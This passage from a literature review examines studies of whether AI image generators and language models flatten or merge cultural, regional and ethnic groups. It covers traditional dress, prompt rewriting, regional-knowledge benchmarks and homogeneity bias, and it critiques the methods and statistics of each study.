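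The researchers' pictures of Indian subgroups are closer to a test with named groups. They asked for a university speaker from Nagaland, a shop owner from Meghalaya and a conference delegate from Assam, three states in India's northeast with many distinct peoples. All three wore something red, a pattern that did not hold for their counterparts from Delhi, Gujarat and Rajasthan. If the generator uses red as a sign for the whole northeast, it is merging the region's peoples to some extent. But the researchers suggest that red may simply be common in traditional dress there, and say they lack the background to be sure.

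Pictures involving caste and religion instead exaggerated the differences between groups. The pictures showed a Brahmin professor teaching in a classroom and a Dalit professor (from the group that the caste system places lowest) teaching outdoors, with students on the ground. They also showed a Muslim bowler for India's national cricket team in a religious skullcap, which Muslim players for India do not usually wear when bowling.

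A proper test would name small peoples in the prompts. Researchers could request images of a Wampanoag, a Navajo and a Lakota person cooking, hiking and at work, then have members of all three nations sort the unlabelled results by nation. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Kiden and colleagues did this, and the national studies below cannot substitute for it. The prompt "A person from Papua New Guinea", for example, covers a country whose people speak more than 800 languages. If a generator produces a single look for that prompt, it may have merged hundreds of peoples, but the prompt did not require it to distinguish them.

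### Counting traditional dress

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) is the widest survey of nationalities. It covers 2,060 pictures, one for each combination of 206 nationalities, five activities and two generators (DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview). Alsudais labelled them by hand and found traditional dress in 28.4%. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. It also varied with the activity, from 12% for someone working on a laptop at home to 45% for a couple cooking.

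Alsudais had no data on what people actually wear, so it is hard to know what the figure should have been. Zero would be wrong, because many men in the Gulf states wear a long robe every day. The figures for sport are easier to interpret. In 15.9% of the pictures of jogging and football, someone was taking part in unsuitable clothes, such as a suit or traditional dress.

None of these percentages measures merging, because Alsudais counted an outfit as traditional even if it belonged to a neighbouring country. This was reasonable, since neighbours often share clothing and few countries have an official costume, but it meant that a Kazakh in Kazakh dress and a Kazakh in Uzbek dress received the same label. The paper does report possible merging in pictures of countries with current or recent wars, which seemed to fall back on a generic regional look. Alsudais suspected that safety filtering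 caused this. OpenAI's system also blocked prompts that named Sudan, South Sudan or Myanmar, so the survey excluded all three. If such filters are common, they could cause both omission and merging for peoples whom the rest of the world knows mainly from war reports.

### Small and large groups on the same measure

Two studies by overlapping teams used the same similarity test to compare pictures of people from several countries. In the older one, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared them using CLIP, an embedding model trained on images and captions. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" closely resembled those of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74), but not those of Papua New Guineans (0.31). The Oceania pictures therefore omit a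 group that makes up roughly a fifth of the region's people. Ghosh and Caliskan also saw no Indigenous people in the pictures of Americans, but this is weaker evidence of omission, because 50 pictures in proportion to the population would include only about one.

The same study measured how much the pictures for one prompt differed from each other. The variance was 0.10 to 0.12 for people from the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. This gap of at least tenfold on one measure is the clearest sign that an image generator made people of some nationalities look far more alike than people of others.

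In the newer study, Ghosh and colleagues compared pictures of people doing something with pictures of people from the same country when the prompt gave no activity. A high score means that little changed, usually because the costume stayed the same. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88, with bare chests and face paint even on a flight. (The main text mentions 25 pictures per prompt, but an appendix to the longer version describes 480 prompts run twice each, so the sample size is uncertain.)

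Population does not explain these results. Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia each have more than 100 million people, whereas New Zealand has about five million. In the newer study, Honduras, with roughly ten million people, scored 0.68 and India scored 0.70. Ghosh and Caliskan cite earlier research that attributes such gaps to how well the training data represent each group. That explanation is plausible, but neither team counted training pictures. Alsudais's survey includes many very small states and could be used to compare them with large ones, but the published analysis groups countries only by region and income.

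Using CLIP to compare the pictures is also a problem. Both teams defend the choice because Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP, but the generator uses it to interpret the prompt, which doesn't make CLIP better at comparing finished pictures. Like the text-embedding models discussed earlier, CLIP may miss differences within a group that was rare in its training data. Ghosh and Caliskan found that its scores agreed closely with human ratings (a kappa of 0.84), but they checked comparisons between different prompts, not the variety within one prompt. Anyone can see the contrast between desks and campfires, so some flattening is certainly real, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

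Sameness can also come from the software around a generator. Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini produced unusually similar pictures when similar prompts were submitted within a short time, even by different users. They suspected that the app was reusing stored intermediate results. A researcher measuring variety in such an app might blame the image model for sameness caused by a cost-saving feature of the app.

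### How prompt rewriting adds generic detail

Some of the generic detail enters before the image model starts to draw, when a language model rewrites the user's prompt. The image model receives only the rewritten prompt. When Alsudais asked DALL-E 3 for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt described "a Middle-Eastern couple, wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". An image model that followed this prompt would draw traditional attire, even if it would have drawn ordinary clothes from the user's own words.

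The phrase "Middle-Eastern" suggests that rewriting could also cause merging. In this example the rewriter also kept the word "Saudi". But if it replaced "Kazakh" with "Central Asian", the prompt would no longer specify which people the user meant, and the image model could easily produce a composite. Alsudais found that rewriting often added broad labels such as "Asian", "African" and "Hispanic", but did not test whether these labels made neighbouring nationalities look alike.

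The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the rewritten cooking prompts and 32% of the coffee-shop prompts, but only 1% of those about working at home. It appeared in half of the rewritten prompts that produced pictures with traditional dress, compared with 17% of the rest. This does not prove that the word caused the dress, because cooking scenes had the most of both, and the word might often have described the food or the kitchen.

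Urman and colleagues tested for causation. They made versions of 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", for 31 combinations of a language and a place, which gave 8,960 prompts including the originals. They then collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The rewrite of a request for someone doing sports in Egypt described a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background. The rewrite of a request for an Australian opposition politician added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

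Their flattening score for a place is the average of two shares:

flattening score = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of a place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest scores on average. Switzerland and Finland had the highest, and at least one of their ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96% of prompts, whatever the subject. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" were typical. Neither country is poor or obscure, so plentiful training material evidently doesn't prevent clichés about a place.

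The score is not suited to detecting merging. Suppose the rewriter added "snow", "pine" and "birch" to every prompt about Finland and every prompt about Sweden. The two countries would become hard to tell apart, but both scores would if anything fall, because a word counts as distinctive only if it is rare elsewhere. Comparing the two countries' rewritten prompts directly would be a better test, and Urman and colleagues have released the prompts needed for it.

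To test whether rewriting prompts causes flattening, the researchers took prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India and gave the original and rewritten versions to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. They calculated flattening scores from another model's descriptions of the pictures. Rewriting raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. Each model used the same settings for both versions, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

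The image models also produced clichés without prompt rewriting. Both drew bindis and dhotis for India from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In the three commercial systems, between 33 and 46% of the words that distinguished a place's pictures were already distinctive in its rewritten prompts. Better instructions for the rewriter could therefore remove part of the problem with fairly little effort, but image models would still add their own clichés. The test covered only countries, so how a rewriter expands "a Hopi kitchen" or "a Rohingya wedding" is still an open question. It matters because a language model that knows little about a people still has to add details to the prompt.

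### Newer generators

Alsudais's survey allows a rough comparison of DALL-E 3 (2023) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (late 2025). Cramér's V in the table measures how strongly traditional dress depends on a country's region or income, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a complete relation).

| | DALL-E 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional dress, all activities | 31.1% | 25.7% |
| Unsuitable dress, jogging and football | 13.6% | 18.2% |
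| Link between region and traditional dress (V) | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Link between income and traditional dress (V) | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The newer generator used traditional dress less often but concentrated it more on particular regions and poorer countries. It put people in traditional dress in 19 of the 21 cooking pictures for the Middle East and North Africa. The two generators come from different companies, so the table doesn't show whether either company's product line improved or got worse. It does show that a more capable generator won't necessarily stop doing this.

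Rewriters have not obviously improved either. Urman and colleagues collected the DALL-E 3 prompts in January 2025 and those from the two later systems in March and April 2026. The places ranked similarly for flattening across all three systems (rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.67). Imagen 4, one of the later two, had the largest share of places with both high prevalence and high spread.

Developers who compare generators by automatic scores may not notice the problem. Alsudais had three models, CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, score how well each picture matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although no prompt had asked for it. GPT-4.1 mini gave them an average of 80.0 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for the other pictures. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the prompt, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored the pictures without traditional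 dress higher. Both models had apparently been treating traditional dress as evidence of nationality. A developer who tuned a generator toward such scores could therefore make traditional dress more common in its pictures.

There is not even a rough comparison of merging over time. Kiden and colleagues tested a single app in 2025 and warn that later versions may behave differently. Repeating the test would take little work, since the original needed only 39 pictures per country and a few people who can tell Kazakh dress from Uzbek dress.

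## Do language models know the differences between groups inside one country?

Most of the image-model studies compared whole countries. Researchers have tested text models in more detail, by asking about regions or ethnic groups within one country and comparing the replies with local people's answers. The main reported scores seem to understate what models know about regional customs, but few of these tests look specifically at a small ethnic group.

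### Five regions of India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on everyday customs in the north, south, east, west and centre of India. They recruited five people from each region through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person had lived in the region for most of their life and answered 611 questions in their own words, on subjects such as greetings, food and festivals. A region got a "gold" answer for marking the models only if at least four of its five people gave the same answer. The benchmark, INDICA, consists of the 515 questions on which at least one region met that threshold, with 1,630 gold answers in total.

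Answers often differed between India's regions. The most common gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west. All five regions had a gold answer for 132 questions, and the five answers matched on 52 of them (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday customs in India are mostly regional, not national.

The conclusion is plausible, but the percentage depends on how strictly one counts. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. An appendix gives a slightly different tally of 106 questions, where GPT-4o's first pass found agreement on 71% and human annotators lowered that to 46%. Samples of five also create some differences by chance. If people in two regions had the same 60 to 40 split on a question, and both samples reached the threshold, the two gold answers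 would differ about a third of the time, compared with 2% for an 80 to 20 split.

People within a region often disagreed too. Of the 3,055 question-region pairs (611 questions in each of five regions), 47% had no gold answer. INDICA leaves those pairs out, so it can help show whether a model confuses regions, but not whether it erases differences within a region.

### Missing knowledge

A model might lack information about customs in South India, or it might have that information and still default to northern customs when a prompt doesn't mention a region. Madhusudan and colleagues tested these two problems with separate tasks. To test for missing information, they named the region in each question ("In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?"), asked for a one-sentence answer, and repeated the question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the eight models tested, graded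 the answers.

Between 13.4% and 20.9% of each model's answers were fully correct, which Madhusudan and colleagues read as a lack of region-specific knowledge. However, only 11 to 18% were wrong. The rest were partly correct, usually because they included too much detail. The judge had to mark an answer down for significant details that the gold answer lacked, even true ones. For example, when asked which ornaments men in Central India wear every day, Qwen3 VL got only half a mark because it mentioned chains and wristwatches as well as rings, and the gold answer was just rings.

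In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only fault in 89 was too much detail. If all such answers counted as right, Claude's score would rise from 14% to about 81%. Some of the added details were probably false, so the true figure lies between the two. Qwen3 VL had both the most fully correct answers and the most wrong ones, as one would expect from a model that gives less detail.

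With half marks for partly correct answers, scores were between 49 and 54% in every region. These similar scores don't rule out merging. A model that gave northern answers for the whole country should do worse in the south and east, but a vague answer can earn half marks almost everywhere. A model that answered "jewellery, clothes or sweets" for every region would have merged all five, and it would still get partial credit in at least four. The rates of fully correct answers differed by 3 to 5 percentage points between regions, which is a notable difference when the average was only about 17%.

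A direct test of merging would compare a model's answers for two regions on the questions where the regions' gold answers differ. The 30 answers each model gave to every question would be enough for this.

### A skewed default

To test which regions' answers models choose by default, Madhusudan and colleagues took the 79 questions with at least three different gold answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions about "Indian cultural practices". The options were the regions' gold answers, without labels. In the table, a ratio of 1 means models chose a region's answers as often as random guessing would.

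| Region | Average ratio | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.37 | 1.25 to 1.46 |
| North | 1.21 | 1.14 to 1.32 |
| South | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| East | 0.82 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| West | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.86 |

Madhusudan and colleagues report that every model's choices differed significantly from random guessing (p < 0.001). But their test treats each model's 2,370 choices as independent, when they come from asking the same 79 questions 30 times each. A model that favours jewellery will probably choose it most of the 30 times. If the repeats added no information, the chi-squared statistics, which measure the distance from random guessing, would be 30 times smaller. The largest would fall from 209 to 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. All eight models lean the same way, which is some reassurance, but they answered the same questions and probably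 learned from much of the same text.

A preference for widespread customs could also look like a preference for a region. If the north and centre shared one answer and the other three regions each had their own, random guessing would pick the shared answer a quarter of the time. A model that always picked the most widespread custom would choose it every time, giving the north and centre a ratio of 4 without any bias toward either. North and Central India agreed with each other more than any other pair of regions, on 68% of the questions that both answered. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the west agreed with them nearly as often (64% and 65%) and models chose its answers least.

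Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the skew comes mainly from the dominance of Hindi text and media, but they did not test this. The choice of standard also matters, as it does for any claim of omission. A baseline of random guessing does not reflect how many people live in each region, and a question about Indian practices in general might reasonably get the answer that most Indians would give.

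INDICA also provides little evidence about small groups. It divides India, a country of more than 1.4 billion people, into five regions. The south alone includes speakers of Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, and the northeast, where many of the country's smaller peoples live, is not a separate region. Participants recruited online are also likely to know more English than most of their neighbours. *SANSKRITI* (2025) divides the country more finely, with 21,853 questions covering all 28 states and 8 union territories, but many of these states have tens of millions of people.

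### Recognising an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions can make models look much better informed. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of metropolitan France. The wrong options often came from other French regions, so a model that confused regions would lose marks. Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 95% right, and the best of the 32 smaller open models got about 76%. Accuracy differed by twelve points between the best-known and least-known regions.

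An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two GLM-5.3 models from another developer still scored 85 to 87%, so strong models can evidently tell French regions apart on many points. The questions came from published French documents and covered transport and the economy as well as traditions. Models have had far more opportunity to learn about these topics than about what a Hopi family gives new parents. The benchmark also excludes Guadeloupe, Réunion and the other overseas regions.

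Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, measured how much the question format matters. They asked models 1,326 questions about Malaysia, whose population includes Malays, Chinese, Indians and many indigenous peoples, each in a closed and an open version. In one question, the model must match four traditional outfits, including that of the Iban, an indigenous people of Borneo, to four states. It either chooses among four ready-made sets of pairs (closed) or works out the pairs itself (open).

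GPT-4o scored 68% on the closed questions and 38% on the open ones, and the other 13 models all scored at least 17 points lower on the open questions. Lucky guesses explain only part of GPT-4o's drop. Correcting for the one-in-four chance of guessing right lowers GPT-4o's closed score to about 57%. The format of the reply also affects scores. MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, went from 19% to 38% on the open questions when it had to reply in a fixed structure, although its knowledge of Malaysia was the same.

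Hew and colleagues don't report scores by ethnic group. A model could do well on Malay customs and very poorly on Iban customs, and the total score would not show the difference.

### Norms of particular subgroups

*CURE* covers many more groups, but in less depth. Its SpecNorm dataset contains 3,766 short scenarios from 145 countries. Each describes a person whose ethnicity, religion or region matters and asks whether some behaviour would be acceptable. Ten models had to explain their answers, and GPT-5 scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how much it drew on the particular subgroup's norms. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.58.

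Models that rely on generalizations about a country will tend to treat its subgroups as alike, so the low scores are a reason for concern. But an explanation can state the right norm without mentioning the group, and mentioning the group doesn't guarantee that the norm is right. A language model generated the scenarios from an existing collection of cultural statements, and human reviewers may have missed some errors about small groups. There are no results for individual groups, and an average of 26 scenarios per country is too few for such results to mean much.

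Studying a single people in depth avoids averaging across groups. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* used indigenous cultural sources, checked by native speakers, to test knowledge of the Igbo of southeastern Nigeria. Most models showed very poor cultural knowledge when prompted in English, and it did not get significantly worse in Igbo. Switching to Igbo mainly harmed the quality of the language in the responses. Difficulty with written Igbo therefore doesn't explain the poor cultural knowledge, and translating the questions into English would not fix it.

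The Igbo are a minority in Nigeria, but they number in the tens of millions. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) includes questions on minority culture in China, such as marriage customs and farming tools, and scores answers partly on whether they reflect an insider's perspective. It draws on existing test sets and on materials such as official language exams, which are probably scarce for the smallest of the country's 56 recognised ethnic groups.

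### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt changes which details a model gives, even when the subject stays the same. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about everyday scenes, such as a person from India having dinner. It then matched the foods, clothes, books and other items in the texts to entries in Wikidata.

Prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety, averaging 26.5 different items compared with 23.6 in other languages, though there were many exceptions. English prompts that named a country usually raised the share of items specific to that country the most. Having plenty of training text about a country does not guarantee variety. For example, English texts about Americans and books mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times out of 500.

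Of all the items a model mentioned about a country in either of two languages, only 11 to 21% appeared in both, depending on the model. A test in one language can therefore miss much of what a model would produce in another. Language may have a smaller effect on whether answers are correct. When Hew and colleagues switched the instructions from Malay to English, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 37% to 41%, but GPT-4o's rose by less than one point.

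Prompting a model in a group's own language doesn't help if the model can barely write that language. Zhao and colleagues dropped Hausa and Yoruba because the open models' texts were very poor and often unrelated to the prompt. Both languages have tens of millions of speakers, far more than most minority languages.

### One consensus or several

A country may not have a single culture for a model to know. Anthropologists test for one with cultural consensus theory, a formal method that dates from 1986. It assumes that people who share a culture tend to give the same answers, and that those who know it best agree most with everyone else. Researchers make a table of how closely each pair of people agrees and calculate its eigenvalues. If the largest is more than three times the second largest, they take this as evidence of one shared culture.

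Simulated people pass this test very easily. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), panels of four personas for each of 20 countries judged 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel passed, with median ratios of 22 and 23 for the two models used, and the four personas were unanimous on about 90% of the dilemmas. Such panels could not reveal which real countries contain more than one culture.

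Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, compared models with real respondents to the World Values Survey. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Their index of diversity is the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, from 0.01 in Japan to 0.66 in Peru. They put questions on 12 topics to ten models, with six wordings of the prompt. For each country and topic, they then calculated how dominant the main pattern of agreement was:

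strength of consensus = v₁ / Σ vᵢ

The models' consensus was stronger than the people's on 10 of the 12 topics in the more diverse countries and on 8 of 12 in the others. On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the people's on at least 80% of questions, but the models' answers agreed with each other more than the people's did. The models' answers also agreed too much on science and technology, where their consensus answer matched the people's on fewer than half of the questions.

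This resembles flattening, but the method partly causes it. Most of the prompts asked how "someone from" the country would answer, which encourages a typical answer, and the temperature was zero, which reduces variation. Sixty replies from ten models are also weak evidence of how much one model's answers would vary if a researcher sampled it many times.

Ethnic diversity made little clear difference to the results. After correction for multiple tests, the gap between the models' strength of consensus and people's differed significantly between more and less diverse countries on only one topic, happiness and well-being. The sample questions for that topic are about whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a cash income. Four of the five less diverse countries are fairly rich, and most of their residents would presumably answer "never", so the difference may reflect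 wealth more than culture.

Pothugunta and Lalor estimated only one consensus per country and did not divide respondents by ethnic group. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes versions of cultural consensus theory that allow several consensus answers within one population. Researchers could use these to look for separate cultures in Malaysia or Peru and then check whether a language model reproduces each one.

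### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Anthropologists object to treating a country as a culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks and criticised several for using nationality as a stand-in for culture, including BLEnD and SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. They argue that national borders, which result from politics and colonial history, cut across some cultures and enclose many others. They also object to using majority votes as correct answers.

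A model that merges small groups can still match the national average. If the River and Hill peoples (60% and 30% yes) were equal in number and made up a whole country, the national figure would be 45%. A model that gave 45% for both would match the national survey exactly, despite erasing the difference between them.

Dividing a country into regions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. INDICA replaces one national answer with five regional ones, but it still discards local disagreements because it requires four of five people to agree. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that caste, religion, and whether people live in urban or rural areas could each matter as much as region.

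The usual defence of country data is that often no other data exists. A national survey of 1,200 people would include only about 12 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation is still useful as one layer among many. Comparisons between countries can also reveal large-scale merging of distinct groups. For instance, GPT-5's estimates of everyday norms varied only 49% as much between societies as survey answers did, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026).

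Country-level test results are more informative about small groups when a model fails than when it succeeds. A model that can't distinguish Uzbeks from Kazakhs is unlikely to do better with the Karakalpaks, a much smaller people within Uzbekistan, but a model that answers every country-level question about Uzbekistan correctly may still have learned nothing about the Karakalpaks.

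## Are minority groups described as more alike than majority groups?

In most language models tested, stories about Black Americans resemble each other more than stories about White Americans do. The gap is modest, and it did not appear when a model had to give one-word answers. Several studies have found a larger loss of variety that affects majority groups as well. Almost all of this work concerns groups that people write about a lot, so it is only indirect evidence about groups that rarely appear in training data.

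### Group status in human psychology

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which social psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. In some later studies, members of high-status groups showed this effect, but members of low-status groups often saw their own group as the more uniform one, which suggests that status matters too. If both groups see the low-status group as more uniform, a model trained on their writing might learn to describe it that way.

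Psychologists disagree about this pattern. Brauer (2001), in *Intergroup Perception in the Social Context*, objected that most of the evidence came from studies of only two groups, such as men and women, where researchers can't tell whether one side is biased or both sides share a belief about which group varies more. Brauer studied doctors, lawyers, hairdressers and waiters. Members of all four occupations saw outsiders as more alike than people in their own occupation, whatever their occupation's status.

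Powerful groups may in fact be more varied. In *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) put 80 people into sessions of eight and randomly assigned four in each session to be "workers", who solved problems, and four to be "judges", who rated the solutions. Other participants later watched videos of the sessions, some without knowing who had the power. The results suggested that the judges really did behave in more varied ways, perhaps because powerful people can more easily ignore what others expect of them. A model that describes a powerful group as more varied than a less powerful one could therefore be partly accurate, but checking this would require a comparison with real people.

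### The first test on a language model

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for this bias in GPT-3.5. They asked for 13 kinds of text, including biographies, social media profiles and horror stories, each about 30 words long and about an African, Asian, Hispanic or White American man or woman. They collected 500 texts for each of 104 prompts, or 52,000 in all. They then used embeddings from the language model BERT to calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written for the same prompt.

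Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037.

All these gaps are statistically significant, but that means little with so many comparisons. Each set of 500 texts forms 124,750 pairs, which gave the study almost 13 million similarity scores, and even a racial gap of 0.002 would have been significant. The test also treated the pairs as independent, although each text belongs to 499 of them. The size of the gaps is more informative. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For women and men, the figure would be 51%.

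The racial gaps kept their direction with six other ways of computing the embeddings, but the gender gap reversed for Asian and White Americans with some embedding models.

Subject matter explains part of the racial gap. GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the prompt named a minority. In the most similar pair of stories about African American men, both heroes overcame stereotypes in a world divided by prejudice. But Lee and colleagues still found the gap when they looked at texts about hardship and the other texts separately.

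The labels may also have affected the result. Writers seldom specify "White American man" where "man" would do. Lee and colleagues think this made their estimate too low, because texts that do mention someone's Whiteness should cover a narrower range of White people. But it could have made the estimate too high if a label with few associations lets a model write about almost anything.

### Other models and one-word answers

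The six-model study by Lee and Jeon, discussed earlier, shows that the effect is not limited to GPT-3.5. Stories about Black Americans were more alike than stories about White Americans in five of the models, but less alike in the sixth.

One suggested cause was that models choose words more predictably when writing about minorities. An earlier version of the same paper, *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025), gave this idea some support. Four models that accept images wrote stories about computer-generated faces. The faces came in pairs with the same features and expression, but one looked Black and the other White. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 chose words slightly more predictably for the Black faces. Ovis1.6 did the reverse, and GPT-4o mini showed no clear racial effect. Lee and Jeon dropped the explanation after the inconsistent results on six models.

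*Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) found a similar effect within one racial group. Models wrote more uniform stories about people whose features looked more typically Black. Stereotypes about appearance seem a likelier cause than a shortage of text, since everyone compared belongs to the same well-documented group.

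One-word answers gave a different result. In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, Lee and Lai (2024) had GPT-4 complete 18 sentences, such as one about which sport a named person is playing. They used 15 first names for each of eight groups and collected 50 completions per name. They calculated the probability of differentiation (PD), which needs no embedding model. Averaged over the 18 sentences, PD was 0.54 for Black names, 0.53 for Hispanic names, 0.51 for White names and 0.50 for Asian names, so there was no overall racial effect.

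The direction of the difference depended on the topic. GPT-4 gave people with Black names more varied ways of commuting than people with White names (0.40 versus 0.13), but it gave people with White names more varied phone apps than people with Asian names (0.65 versus 0.45). It also depended on the prompt. Lee and Lai tried GPT-3.5, then group labels instead of names, then broader questions, and finally "individual" instead of "person". Even after that last change, only 7 of 72 comparisons matched the originals, when about 60 should have matched if the real effects had stayed the same.

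That figure probably makes the differences look more erratic than they are. The published effect sizes appear to divide each gap by the uncertainty of the estimates and to treat 1,000 resamples of the data as 1,000 separate observations. For sport, the 95% range for PD was 0.64 to 0.79 for White names and 0.57 to 0.75 for Black names, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Yet the range for the effect size was only 1.22 to 1.41. With ranges that narrow, many repeats would fail to match by chance alone. The nearly equal averages for the four racial groups don't depend on this calculation.

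Lee and Lai suggest that bias in the embedding models caused the racial gap in previous work. This is possible, because the seven sets of embeddings in the GPT-3.5 study all came from closely related models. But the extra stories about hardship are a difference in the content of the stories themselves. And one-word answers leave out plot and phrasing, which account for much of the similarity between stories.

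Some differences in content show up without an embedding model. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examined 150,000 stories that five language models wrote about American students. The prompts specified no names or ethnicities. A student called Maria appeared in 13,346 stories and was struggling in about 93% of them. Sarah, the most common name, was a high achiever in about half of her stories and had the weaker role in fewer than a quarter. The models gave Maria much less varied roles than Sarah. However, this comparison involves only two names, and half of the prompts required both a star student and a struggling one, so the models had to give someone the weaker role in those stories.

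Researchers could check the embedding models directly by using a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) proposes one for a different claim, that language models all give similar answers to open-ended questions. Much of the similarity of about 0.7 behind that claim arises because two answers to one prompt share a language, a topic, an approximate length and a chatty register. The proposed baseline is the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For homogeneity bias, each group would need its own baseline. If an embedding model rated two unrelated plots about Black characters as more alike than two unrelated plots about White characters, that part of the gap between the groups would come from the embedding model.

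### Flattening everyone or flattening minorities more

The studies of homogeneity bias compare a model's output for one group with its output for another, and do not include answers from real people. The invented figures below illustrate why this matters, with the real spread of a majority group's answers set to 1.0.

| | Real spread: majority, minority | Model's spread: majority, minority | Share kept: majority, minority |
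|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% |
| Case B | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.4 | 50%, 40% |
| Case C | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.4 | 50%, 50% |
| Case D | 1.0, 1.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 40% |

The model reduces variation within both groups in every case, but it reduces the minority's variation more only in B and D. A test based only on the model's output would find homogeneity bias in B and C. The finding in C would be wrong because the minority really is less varied there, and the test would miss the minority's extra loss of variation in D.

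Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with people's. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and asked them and four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna) open-ended questions. They told each model to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, such as a Black woman living in America. For each identity and question, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model, and removed words that named the identity.

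The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity, including White people, men and people with no disability, on nearly all of the four measures. When asked what life is like for non-binary people, the models often described others ignoring their pronouns. One human participant called pronouns complicated and used both he/him and they/them. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduced variety to training that rewards the most likely text.

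One of the four measures is weaker than the others because people placed their own answers on a five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The two GPT models tended to cover only three of the five points in 100 answers, but that may be because GPT-3.5 avoided the ends of the scale. The measures based on wording and embeddings don't have this problem.

These results are good evidence that models flatten everyone, but they do not establish that models flatten minorities more, because Wang and colleagues compared each group with its own members and did not rank the groups by how much variety they had lost. The GPT-3.5 study and its follow-ups show that models often describe minorities as more alike, but they lack the human answers needed to distinguish case B from case C. Neither line of work therefore directly supports the claim that minorities lose a larger share of their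 real variety, although the claim may well be true.

### Outsiders' voices, names and temperature

The models Wang and colleagues tested also tended to answer as outsiders imagine a group's members would, as described earlier for people with impaired vision, non-binary people and White people. On political questions such as immigration, the pattern was weaker and involved different groups. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and in 26 or 27 for people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women, but in only 15 for White people. When the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, identity made little difference to anyone's answers, and the effect disappeared.

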